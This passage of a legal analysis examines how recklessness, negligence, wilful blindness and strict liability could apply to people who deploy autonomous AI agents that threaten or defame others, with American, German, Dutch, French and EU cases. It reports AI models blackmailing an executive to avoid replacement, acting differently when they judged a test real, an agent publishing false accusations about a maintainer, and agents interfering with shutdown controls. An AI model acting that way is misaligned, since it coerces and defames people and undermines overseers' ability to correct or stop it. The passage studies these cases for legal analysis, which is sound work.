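"Consciously" means the deployer must actually have had the risk in mind. Messages in which the deployer discussed an earlier threat would be good evidence. A general warning on an installation screen would be poor evidence, since people click through such warnings without reading them, and even a careful reader learns only that the software makes mistakes.

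A risk does not become "substantial" at any fixed percentage. In *People v. Hall* (2000), Nathan Hall, an off-duty ski lift operator, had skied out of control down a slope at Vail and killed another skier. Two lower courts rejected a charge of reckless manslaughter because such a collision was less than 50% likely to be fatal. Colorado's Supreme Court sent the case to trial, holding that a risk well below 50% can be substantial and that the seriousness of the possible harm matters as well as its likelihood. A jury later convicted Hall only of criminally negligent homicide.

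Courts also have to decide whose estimate of the probability counts. Someone who knew everything about the model, the prompt and the random numbers it would use could predict each message exactly. Johnson, in *Knowledge, Risk, and Wrongdoing*, notes that courts routinely treat the objective probability of harm as relevant to guilt, although most theorists think no such probability exists. He sides with the courts on the basis that the Code judges a risk by the circumstances known to the defendant. Deploying the same agent can therefore be a substantial risk for someone who has seen it threaten people and a negligible one for someone who has not.

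Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends on the benefit of taking it. A surgeon may perform an operation that will probably kill the patient if the patient has no better chance of survival. An agent that fixes scientific software does useful work, but that doesn't justify every way of running it. If the deployer could have read each blog post before publication, the prosecutor would ask what they gained by not doing so. A hobbyist with one agent may have saved a few minutes a day. Someone whose agent answers thousands of urgent messages could offer a better justification.

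Recklessness also requires a gross deviation from proper conduct, so the jury must decide whether the deployer's behaviour was bad enough to deserve punishment. Jurors know roughly how a careful person drives or skis, but they know much less about how a careful person supervises an agent. The defence could point out that many people let their agents post unattended, which might persuade a jury even though a common practice can still be dangerous.

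### One agent and a million agents

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each agent sends 200 messages a month and that one message in 10,000, at random, is a threat of violence.

| Agents | Messages a month | Chance of at least one threat in a month | Expected threats in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about 2% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 20,000 | about 86% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 million | practically certain | 20,000 |

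The deployer of a single agent faces a 0.01% chance of a threat with each message and about a 21% chance of at least one threat over a year. After just under three years, at least one threat is more likely than not. Whether the risk looks substantial depends on whether the court considers one message, one month or the whole period. The longer periods seem fairer to the prosecution's case because the deployer decided to start the agent and keep it running but made no decision about individual messages. However, if the court chooses a long enough period, the risk from almost any agent will look substantial.

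Real threats probably wouldn't occur at random either. Suppose instead that the agent makes threats only when someone has just rejected its work, and that one message in 100 is a reply to a rejection. The average is still one threat in 10,000 messages, but one in 100 of the replies to rejections is a threat. A deployer who knows this pattern, hears about a rejection and tells the agent to handle it is taking 100 times the average risk.

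A company that runs a million of these agents for its customers can be practically certain that they will threaten about 20,000 people next month, without knowing whom. Read literally, the Code's definition of knowledge would make the company a knowing wrongdoer, while someone who ran one identical agent would be reckless at most.

The obvious objection is that every large enterprise would then be guilty. A firm that builds enough skyscrapers knows that some of its workers will die, and a carmaker knows that some of its customers will. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes this statistical knowledge from knowing that an act will hurt a particular person or someone in a small group. He defends the law's practice of treating the two differently, although Helmreich and Pritchard, in *Against the Odds*, credit him with showing that the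 moral difference is hard to pin down. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, draws a similar line, limiting liability based on near-certainty to cases where the defendant knew that harm would come to a particular victim or to someone in a small, local group.

That line seems right for agents too. Otherwise, a company could commit a more serious offence simply by gaining customers, even if each of its agents were safer than its competitors'. The answer would change if the company's records showed that one agent had threatened the same maintainer every week for a month. The company would then have good reason to expect a threat to a particular person, however many agents it ran.

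But a low rate of harm doesn't prove that a company was careful. Helmreich and Pritchard imagine two bus companies whose brakes fail in rare weather. One secretly welcomes the occasional crash because accidents send customers to its safer and more profitable car service. The other refuses to listen to researchers who may have found a free way to fix the brakes. Both have the same accident rate as a company that does its best. Helmreich and Pritchard are writing about negligence, but their example also bears on whether a risk is unjustifiable. Twenty thousand threats among 200 million messages might be acceptable from a company that had tried every reasonable safeguard, but reckless from one that had turned down a cheap filter.

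One argument is that large organisations can't be expected to react to individual dangers. A truck driver can brake when a pedestrian steps into the road, but the owner of the trucking company isn't in the cab. This argument is weaker for a company that runs agents, because software can check every message before it goes out.

A company with a million agents will also struggle to deny that it noticed the risk, since it probably counts such failures. The law on attributing knowledge to companies would still generally require the prosecution to identify employees who knew the figures. The prosecution would then have to show that continuing to run the agents was unjustifiable, but not that anyone foresaw a particular threat.

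### Conditional intent in Germany and the Netherlands

German and Dutch law have no general category of recklessness. They treat reckless conduct as either negligence or conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*), which counts as a form of intention. In Germany, a person has conditional intent if they recognise that a result is possible and not entirely remote, and accept it for the sake of what they want. If they seriously trust that it won't happen, they are only negligent, even though they saw the risk.

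In a German case from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They rejected strangling him with a leather strap because it might kill him, and chose a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, so they used the strap, and he died. They would have preferred him to live, but the Federal Court of Justice held that they had accepted his death. In 2020, the same court upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced through central Berlin at about 160 km/h and killed another driver.

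In the Dutch version, which the threats offence uses, the chance that the defendant accepted must be considerable. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this strictly in cases about HIV. In 2003 it held that the required chance does not depend on how serious the result would be. In 2005 it held that unprotected sex by a man who knew he was infected did not normally create a considerable chance of infection. Colorado's court, by contrast, took the gravity of the harm into account in *Hall*. On the invented figures, a Dutch court would probably not find that a deployer had accepted a considerable chance of a threat in one month, and it could not accept a lower chance because death threats are frightening.

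Conditional intent is in one way narrower than American recklessness. A deployer who has seen one threat may think another is possible but sincerely believe that a new version of the model has fixed the problem. In Germany that belief could reduce the case to negligence, which is a crime only where a statute says so. In the United States the deployer would still be aware of a risk, and the jury would have to decide whether relying on the new version was reasonable enough. But conditional intent is also broader, because it can satisfy the intent requirement of many offences, whereas an American prosecutor can't use a deployer's acceptance of a risk to prove the intent that *Brandenburg* requires.

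### Choosing not to look

A deployer might avoid reading an agent's messages so as not to learn anything incriminating. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat some people who avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

The leading modern case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. A subsidiary of Global-Tech Appliances had copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer on which SEB held a US patent. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. The Court found that the subsidiary met both requirements. It had borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, and said that its test excluded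 people who were merely reckless or negligent. It rejected a lower court's looser test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk".

That rejected test fits many absent deployers. A person who knows an agent might threaten someone and doesn't bother to check is indifferent to a known risk. They might be reckless, but they are not wilfully blind, because they don't believe a threat is highly probable and have taken no active steps to avoid finding out.

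Choosing not to read an agent's output therefore isn't by itself wilful blindness. People leave logs unread because they are busy, because they trust the software, or because reading everything would defeat the point of having an agent. The choice looks worse if something prompted it. If a deployer receives three complaints about threats, then turns off the alerts and sets the logs to delete themselves every hour, a jury could find that they believed more threats were likely and took deliberate steps to avoid seeing them. The hospital manager would be in a similar position if they cancelled an audit because they expected it to uncover fraud.

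The company with a million agents is harder to classify. If it stops searching its logs for threats while knowing that they contain some, it has deliberately avoided learning which messages are threats. But the chance that any particular message is a threat is still one in 10,000, far from a high probability. A prosecutor who had to prove that the company knew about a particular threat would probably fail. The decision to stop searching would be much better evidence of recklessness than of knowledge.

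A German court could infer that a deployer accepted a threat, as conditional intent requires, if they saw the danger and did not care whether it happened. They need not have deliberately avoided the truth. Leaving the messages unread might help to show indifference, but the prosecution must first prove that the deployer recognised the danger. Unread messages can't prove that, since someone who had never thought about the danger would also leave them unread.

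### What deployers can foresee

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, provides the best-known evidence that agents can write coercive messages without anyone asking them to. In its tests, a model working as an email agent at a fictional company learned from the emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to replace it that afternoon. The model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. In this version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling models not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

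These percentages can't be used to estimate how often a deployed agent will threaten someone. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of protecting its goal, and gave it information about the affair. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, compared with 7% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas in which models across the industry sometimes misbehaved badly.

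The tests would help a prosecutor show that the danger was discoverable, which is enough for negligence. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need evidence that the deployer knew about the tests or something similar. The kind of harm the deployer knew about also matters. A threat to reveal an affair is closer to a threat of violence than a rude comment is, but a deployer who expects blackmail doesn't necessarily expect a death threat.

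Newer models have failed in other ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. None of these is a threat, so a deployer can learn from them that current agents can behave badly, but they are little evidence of whether agents will frighten anyone. Case studies also can't show how common a failure is.

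Evidence from real deployments is growing, but little of it concerns speech. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted databases, break-ins to computer systems, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. In a survey by the security company Salt Security, reported in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure includes suspicions and actions of every kind, so it provides almost no evidence about threats or defamation.

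One incident does involve harmful speech. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, as Cross also reports. Such a tip could lead police to an innocent person. A developer that has disclosed one can hardly claim later that it was unaware of the risk, though someone who runs an agent at home and missed the news could still claim this.

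Nobody seems to know how often agents harass people. In November, Matias (2026) linked to the MJ Rathbun story on social media, predicted that both unintentional and directed harassment by agents would become more common, and asked whether anyone was collecting examples. Until someone does, expert witnesses will have no reliable figure to replace the invented rate of one in 10,000, and prosecutors will have to rely on what the deployer in each case had seen the agent do.

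### The MJ Rathbun deployer

Almost all of this evidence is too recent to show what MJ Rathbun's deployer knew in February 2026. Only the 2025 tests came before the article about Shambaugh, and nobody has shown that the deployer had heard of them.

Before publication, the deployer knew that the agent was posting without review and knew at least the lines they had typed in SOUL.md. Shambaugh suspects that a human wrote several of the file's lines, because of mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and a misspelling of "amendment". Someone who also typed "Don't stand down" might have expected arguments without expecting false accusations, let alone a threat of violence. Shambaugh writes that if the deployer wrote the file, the article was a predictable consequence that came about through "negligence / apathy". If the deployer should have predicted it and didn't, that was negligence.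 Apathy would amount to recklessness only if the deployer had recognised the danger and ignored it.

For this period, the defence could cite Shambaugh's acceptance that this type of attack had not happened before, and a blogger he quotes who calls the file "a very tame configuration". The prosecution's best evidence would be the deployer's habit of answering the agent's reports of comments with "you respond, dont ask me". If the deployer sent those words about Shambaugh's rejection, they left the reply to the agent when a hostile one was most likely. But the deployer said only that they usually replied that way, and nobody has produced a log from that night. On the public evidence, the deployer was at most negligent when the article appeared.

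The first complaints changed what the deployer knew. A prosecutor could use the deployer's reply to the agent, "you should act more professional", to show that the deployer knew it had misbehaved. The defence would say that the deployer was trying to correct the agent, not disregarding the risk. Both could be true. In Germany the reply might show that the deployer trusted the problem was solved, while an American jury would ask whether five words were an adequate response.

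If the deployer didn't read the article at that point, they would also have to explain why. Avoiding it for fear of what it contained might be wilful blindness, but the evidence suggests the deployer wasn't trying to avoid finding out. They followed the agent's work through the blog and regularly asked it, "any blog updates?"

The deployer's position became much harder to defend during the six days that the agent kept running. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the outcome of their experiment to stop it. If so, they risked another attack out of curiosity, which is a poor justification.

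But no second attack came, and as far as Shambaugh could tell, the agent attacked nobody else. Recklessness is a mental state, not an offence, so the prosecution would need something unlawful that the agent wrote or caused during those days. The original article stayed online, but whether the deployer had a duty to remove it is a separate question from whether they were reckless about a new one.

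If the agent had published false accusations about a second maintainer on the fourth day, the deployer could hardly have claimed that the risk had not occurred to them. If it had instead threatened to burn down that maintainer's house, they would have had a better defence, because an article accusing someone of prejudice gives little warning of a death threat.

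## Negligence and strict liability

If MJ Rathbun's deployer was only careless, a prosecutor who had to prove recklessness would fail. To show fault in a civil negligence claim, the victim may need to prove only carelessness, and under strict liability the victim would not need to prove fault at all. Some scholars think the law should rely on these lower standards whenever an AI system produces the words.

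### Ayres and Balkin's argument

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument. Ayres and Balkin start from the premise that AI programs, or at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that people do. Many areas of law, including criminal law and the law on speech, make liability depend on intention or some other state of mind, so someone who uses a program instead of a person might escape liability. If a human debt collector threatens someone, he is guilty and his employer may be too, but if an AI agent writes the same threat unprompted, there may be nobody with a guilty mind. Ayres and Balkin think that nobody should owe a lighter duty because they replaced a person with a program. They conclude that the law should hold the people and companies behind a program to objective standards, which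 do not depend on what anyone was thinking.

The argument also needs the premise that the law's reasons for considering states of mind don't apply to programs. According to Ayres and Balkin, the best reasons are to protect human liberty and to avoid scaring people away from lawful speech. The second is also why the Court rejected negligence in *Counterman*. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be scared away from speaking.

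They suggest that a court could either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained or ran the program took reasonable care. Under the second method, a failure to take reasonable care would be enough for liability even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. Where the law already demands more than reasonable care, as it does of people who manage other people's money, the higher standard would still apply when they use a program.

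The premise about intentions is disputed, but the argument could hold without it, because a court could not collect damages from an agent even if it had intentions. The premise about fear is easier to challenge, because the company that runs a program can fear liability even if the program can't. A company that had to pay for every careless mistake about a politician might block all answers about politicians' misconduct, including true ones.

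Ayres and Balkin reply that listeners' interests don't usually change the standard. Their example is that someone who libels a public figure with actual malice can't use the public's wish to hear the story as a defence. But that speaker knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. The example doesn't explain why the public should lose true information because a company fears making honest mistakes. The Supreme Court created the actual malice rule largely to prevent that loss.

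The argument is also much weaker for punishment than for compensation. Ayres and Balkin work through two applications, defamation and copyright, which are both mainly civil. If a state applied their approach to threats, it could imprison a deployer for carelessness. Presuming intention would raise a further problem. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court reversed a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jury might have thought this relieved the state of proving intent. If a court presumed what an agent intended and then attributed that intention to the deployer, the effect would be much the same.

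### Defamation as a design fault

Suppose someone asks a language model to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin compare the model to a badly designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with actual malice. They also reject a comparison with a careless journalist, because a model does not research a story and check its sources as a journalist should.

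Several companies may share that responsibility. One trains the base model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to the public. Each would owe a duty that depends on its role. Reasonable care would include choosing training material carefully, filtering harmful output, testing, and updating the system when new problems appear. They should also warn users when the risk of a false or damaging answer is high, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

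People who prompt a model and publish the result would mostly face ordinary defamation rules, but Ayres and Balkin would treat someone who sets out to generate damaging material about a public figure, regardless of whether it is true, as having actual malice. They think anyone who asks a model for such material should know that the model may make things up, and should check the output before publishing it. They accept that this duty to check could shrink if models become reliable enough.

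If another AI agent wrote the prompt, they would return to the product approach. That seems to fit MJ Rathbun, which decided for itself what to research and write. A court would examine the choices of OpenClaw's programmers, the companies behind the models and the deployer, and Shambaugh wouldn't have to prove that the deployer knew the article contained falsehoods. This would help him most if a court considered him a public figure, but *Sullivan* would then require him to prove actual malice. A state court can't replace that requirement with a reasonable care standard unless the Supreme Court decides that *Sullivan* doesn't apply to AI output.

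### Duty, products and model design

A negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) focuses on the duty. Courts have seldom held people liable for harm caused by bad advice or wrong information, so a claimant can't assume that a duty exists just because an AI system's words led to an injury.

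In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check whether the book was accurate.

Defamation law has long protected people against careless falsehoods about them, but someone frightened by an agent's unplanned threat may have less protection. Many American states allow claims for distress caused by carelessness only in limited circumstances, such as when the claimant was in physical danger or saw a close relative get hurt. A maintainer who loses a week of sleep over an agent's message might have no negligence claim.

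Another proposal, from Nina Brown's *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), would let people sue over a chatbot's false accusation as they would over a defective product. They could then challenge the chatbot's design without finding a person who knew the accusation was false. In many states, they would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This test for design defects is close to negligence, although lawyers usually call product liability strict.

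Brown's approach faces two difficulties in existing law. First, courts may not accept that a chatbot's words are a product. The mushroom readers lost on this point too, because the court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book, though it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different. Second, product liability normally compensates people for injuries and damaged property, not for harm to their reputations.

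In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley work through examples involving defamation, criminal conduct and a wrongful death. They argue that liability often depends on technical details of a system's design, such as whether it quotes a web page or composes its own answer. If it composes answers, a claimant alleging negligence could ask why the developer didn't train it to check accusations against a source, or to decline to answer when it found none.

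Henderson and colleagues also urge courts to consider what their rulings will encourage designers to do. If safety tests become the main evidence against the companies that run them, companies may run fewer. This danger is greater under a recklessness rule, because a developer that never tests for a problem may never become aware of it. Under a negligence rule, the failure to test is itself evidence of fault.

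### What reasonable care could require of a deployer

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand explained how to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was careless. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Omitting the precaution is negligent if:

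B < P × L

Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

The same calculation applies to an unattended agent, here with invented figures. Suppose that one in every 200 blog posts an agent writes about a named person contains a false accusation, and that each accusation causes $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is $50 a post. If the deployer values their time at $60 an hour, spending five minutes reading a post costs $5, so publishing it unread is negligent. Suppose the agent also sends routine messages, and one in 100,000 causes $10,000 of damage. The expected loss is ten cents a message, but reading each one for 30 seconds costs 50 cents. A reasonable deployer wouldn't have to read them all, although an automatic filter that cost a cent a message might be worth using if it caught enough of the harmful ones.

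Courts rarely have figures like these, and juries decide most such questions by judgement. But the formula helps explain why precautions would vary from one agent to another. An agent that fixes bugs can propose code and answer comments on it without publishing articles about the people who reject its code, so its deployer could confine it to technical discussions or block posts that name individuals. If the deployer wants it to have a blog, they could read any post about a real person before it goes up.

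A reader can't always tell from a post alone that it is false. To check the claims about Shambaugh's record of contributions, someone would have had to look at that record. But almost anyone would have seen from the article's tone that it needed checking.

A reasonable deployer would also keep logs, check them periodically, and set alerts for complaints. They would have a quick way to stop the agent and be willing to use it. MJ Rathbun's deployer could stop the agent but did not do so for six days. The isolated virtual machine was a real precaution, but it mainly protected the deployer's own files and accounts and did nothing for the people the agent wrote about.

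Even if many people let their agents post unattended, doing so could still be negligent. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. This reasoning would also help someone suing an AI company that relies on industry standards in its defense, as OpenAI did in *Walters*.

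A negligence rule also removes most of the incentive a recklessness rule gives deployers not to read what their agents write, because failing to read it may itself be negligent.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

In January 2026, Google suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") when people typed in the name of Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop. Above the results for that search, it showed an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview. One version began by confirming that the business was known for dubious practices, then described subscription traps, frequent name changes and unanswered letters, and advised readers on what to do.

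The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. Both versions of the summary in the case cited a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher. The publisher and a related company complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked them for more information.

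On 28 May the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. Google was therefore a direct infringer, meaning someone whose own conduct causes the harm, and could not use the protection EU law gives to companies that host other people's content.

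Google had argued that it was only displaying information from other websites. The judges answered that the AI had summarised and evaluated that information in its own words and under its own headings. Above all, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had offered the AI to the public, and only Google could influence the algorithms. The judges also worried that if Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusations.

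Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. The court held that a person who makes a statement isn't excused just because others could disprove it with some research. It compared users to people who read only the headlines on a front page, and found nothing in the overview itself to suggest it was unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

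German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court classified some of the AI's claims as opinions. But it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's convictions. This reasoning is close to Ayres and Balkin's premise that the usual reasons for protecting speakers don't apply to programs.

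The court could fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach of the order, or detain its managers for up to six months. It also made Google pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had not requested damages, and the court awarded none. It rejected two of their complaints. One concerned a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to require Google to prove it. The other concerned a statement that did not appear in the overviews.

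Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). No appeal decision seems to have been reported yet. A higher court could uphold the order on a narrower ground. LG München I accepted that Google's duty to check a statement might begin only when someone complains, but did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice.

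The court's reasoning fits an agent's article in one respect, since MJ Rathbun's article was new writing and no other website had made its accusations first. But Google controlled both the AI and the service that displayed its output, while control over MJ Rathbun was divided among the deployer, OpenClaw's programmers and several model companies. A court could most easily give an order to the deployer, who controlled the blog.

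Strict liability could also make useful services disappear. In *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Techdirt, 2026), Glyn Moody points out that nobody can make AI answers completely reliable. Google could remove AI Overviews from its German search page, but a company whose whole business is a chatbot might have to leave Germany. He also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unviable. If a business can't afford to pay for the harm it does, that is a reason for it to close, but not a decisive one if it also brings large benefits to people who don't pay for them.

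### The autocomplete rulings of 2013

Courts in France and Germany faced a simpler version of this problem in 2013. Google's autocomplete suggests ways to finish a search, based partly on what other people have typed. In France, people who typed "lyonnaise de g" saw the suggestion "lyonnaise de garantie escroc" ("escroc" means "crook"). Lyonnaise de garantie sued for public insult under the press law of 1881.

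The Paris Court of Appeal ordered the removal of the suggestion and awarded the company one euro in damages. It reasoned that algorithms are products of the human mind and that Google's staff could correct the suggestions. It also relied on a presumption that people who publish insults mean harm. The Cour de cassation (2013), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, overturned that decision on 19 June. It held that Google could not have intended to make the remark, because the process was automatic and its results were random. It sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles.

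This was a civil claim, but the 1881 law makes public insult an offence, so the ruling is closer to criminal law than the Munich decision is. A deployer prosecuted in France, or X and xAI in the Paris investigation of Grok, could cite it to argue that nobody willed the words of an unattended agent.

The prosecution could fairly reply that the Cour de cassation also relied on the suggestion having no meaning of its own beyond putting some words side by side to help with a search. An article that calls someone prejudiced and insecure plainly does have a meaning of its own. But that shows only that the agent's words can be an insult, not that a person intended them.

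Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had reached a different result a month earlier in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). The case concerned the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics. When people typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". He said he had no connection with either. Two lower courts in Cologne had rejected his claim. The second had reasoned that the suggestions showed users only what other people had searched for or what they might find on other websites.

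The BGH disagreed. It held that users expect suggestions to relate to the name they typed, so these suggestions implied a real link between the man and fraud. Google's program had made the connection, so the suggestions were Google's own content. But because developing the software was a legitimate business, Google was liable only if it had failed to take sufficient precautions. Checking every suggestion in advance would be impossible or unreasonably difficult, so Google's duty to check normally began when it learned of a violation. It then had to prevent similar violations.

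The Munich court decided that AI Overviews went further than autocomplete, since they answer questions rather than suggest them. Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on, and people don't need overviews to use the internet.

The French and German rulings of 2013 conflict less than they appear to. The French court was deciding whether Google had committed an insult, which depends on the will behind the words, while the German court was mainly deciding whether Google had to stop, a question that doesn't depend on intent.

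### Orders, damages and punishment without fault

Under German law, a court can order a person to stop conduct that interferes with someone else's rights, even if the person was not at fault. The BGH added that not knowing the relevant facts is no defence to such an order. This is fair because the order concerns future conduct, not blame for the past, and complying may require only removing a few sentences.

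Damages differ because they compensate for past harm. The German Civil Code generally requires intention or negligence before a court can award them for an injury to a person's rights. In the autocomplete case, the founder also sought compensation for harm to his personality rights. The BGH sent that claim back to the Cologne court, noting that such compensation is available only within narrow limits.

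To punish defendants is also to declare publicly that they deserved to suffer, which is false if they did nothing wrong. Germany's Constitutional Court applied this principle in 1966 when it held that even the fines that enforce injunctions require fault. Google can therefore be subject to the Munich order without being to blame for the original overviews. But if the AI repeats a banned claim, a court can fine Google only if someone responsible for obeying the order was at fault.

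An order of this kind could have removed the article about Shambaugh without anyone having to decide who intended it. It would have been less useful to the agent's next target, because it would have covered only particular claims about Shambaugh. American courts are also much more reluctant to ban speech, and often refuse to before a trial has established that a statement is false.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

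The European Union's new *Product Liability Directive* covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, a court can consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. In some circumstances, the court may presume a defect or its effects if the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove them.

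The directive almost certainly doesn't cover harm to reputation on its own, though national defamation law still applies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for professional purposes. Pure financial loss and invasions of privacy don't qualify by themselves. Only human beings can claim, so a company like Wolf River Electric or the Munich publishers could not. A person like Shambaugh could claim only if the article had caused one of the listed harms, such as a diagnosed psychological illness.

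A threat could more easily cause such an illness, but the victim might then have to overcome the rule that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Courts have yet to settle whether the same reasoning covers an agent's message. A developer would argue that the message is also just information, and the victim would answer that the defect lay in the software that composed and sent it.

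The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain. Someone who only runs an agent is not liable under it, although a person who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others can count as its manufacturer. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. That exemption might protect OpenClaw's volunteers, but not a company that built OpenClaw into a product and sold it.

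### Whether American free-speech law permits less than recklessness

In the 1950s, Los Angeles made it a crime for a bookseller to have an obscene book in the shop, even if the bookseller didn't know what was in it. A court convicted Eleazar Smith under this law and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Smith v. California* (1959). It reasoned that if booksellers were liable for books they hadn't read, they would sell only books they had read, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well as obscene ones. The Court accepted that a state can hold sellers of bad food strictly liable, but held that freedom of speech prevents it from treating booksellers the same way.

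*Smith* is the best authority against punishing a deployer for a message without proof of any mental state. But the Court did not decide what mental state a prosecutor must prove, and it left open whether circumstances might require a bookseller to look inside a book. *Smith* therefore rules out strict criminal liability for distributing books, but not necessarily liability for negligence.

The comparison between a bookseller and a deployer is also imperfect. The public would lose books by human authors if booksellers had to read everything they sold, whereas a similar duty for deployers would mean losing some machine-written text that nobody had thought worth reviewing before it was posted. A court might consider that a much smaller loss, unless people depended on the agent for quick answers.

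For human speakers, the minimum level of fault the First Amendment requires depends on the type of case. *Counterman* requires recklessness for a criminal threat, while *Gertz* allows a private person to sue for defamation on proof of negligence. If AI output is not protected speech, the First Amendment might permit a lower standard for an agent's messages, including in criminal cases.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company that ran Character.AI, among others, alleging negligence and defective design. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with the platform's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words. In 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue and wrote that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was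 speech.

Conway also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. Her early trial-court ruling left the main question open, and no appeal court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue for First Amendment protection of AI output because a company makes choices about what its model should and shouldn't write, and users have a right to receive information and to use the model to create their own speech. The Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive speech even from sources that may have no First Amendment rights themselves. In 1965, for instance, it struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold foreign communist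 propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing.

Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model's output does not communicate any person's message, because its makers don't know what it will write and don't mean to express it. His argument fits MJ Rathbun's article well if the deployer's account is true, but it fits less well when a campaign group tells an agent to promote its views and approves of what it posts.

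The right to receive speech is also a weak defence for a threat, because the recipient doesn't want it. It is stronger for an article about a public controversy, which many people may want to read even if an AI wrote it. A court could therefore protect some AI output without requiring proof of recklessness for every harmful message an agent sends.

*Elonis* rules out convictions based on negligence under the current federal threats law. Even if the Constitution allowed such convictions, Congress would have to change the law first.

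| Standard | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Who is caught | Main cost | Examples in current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
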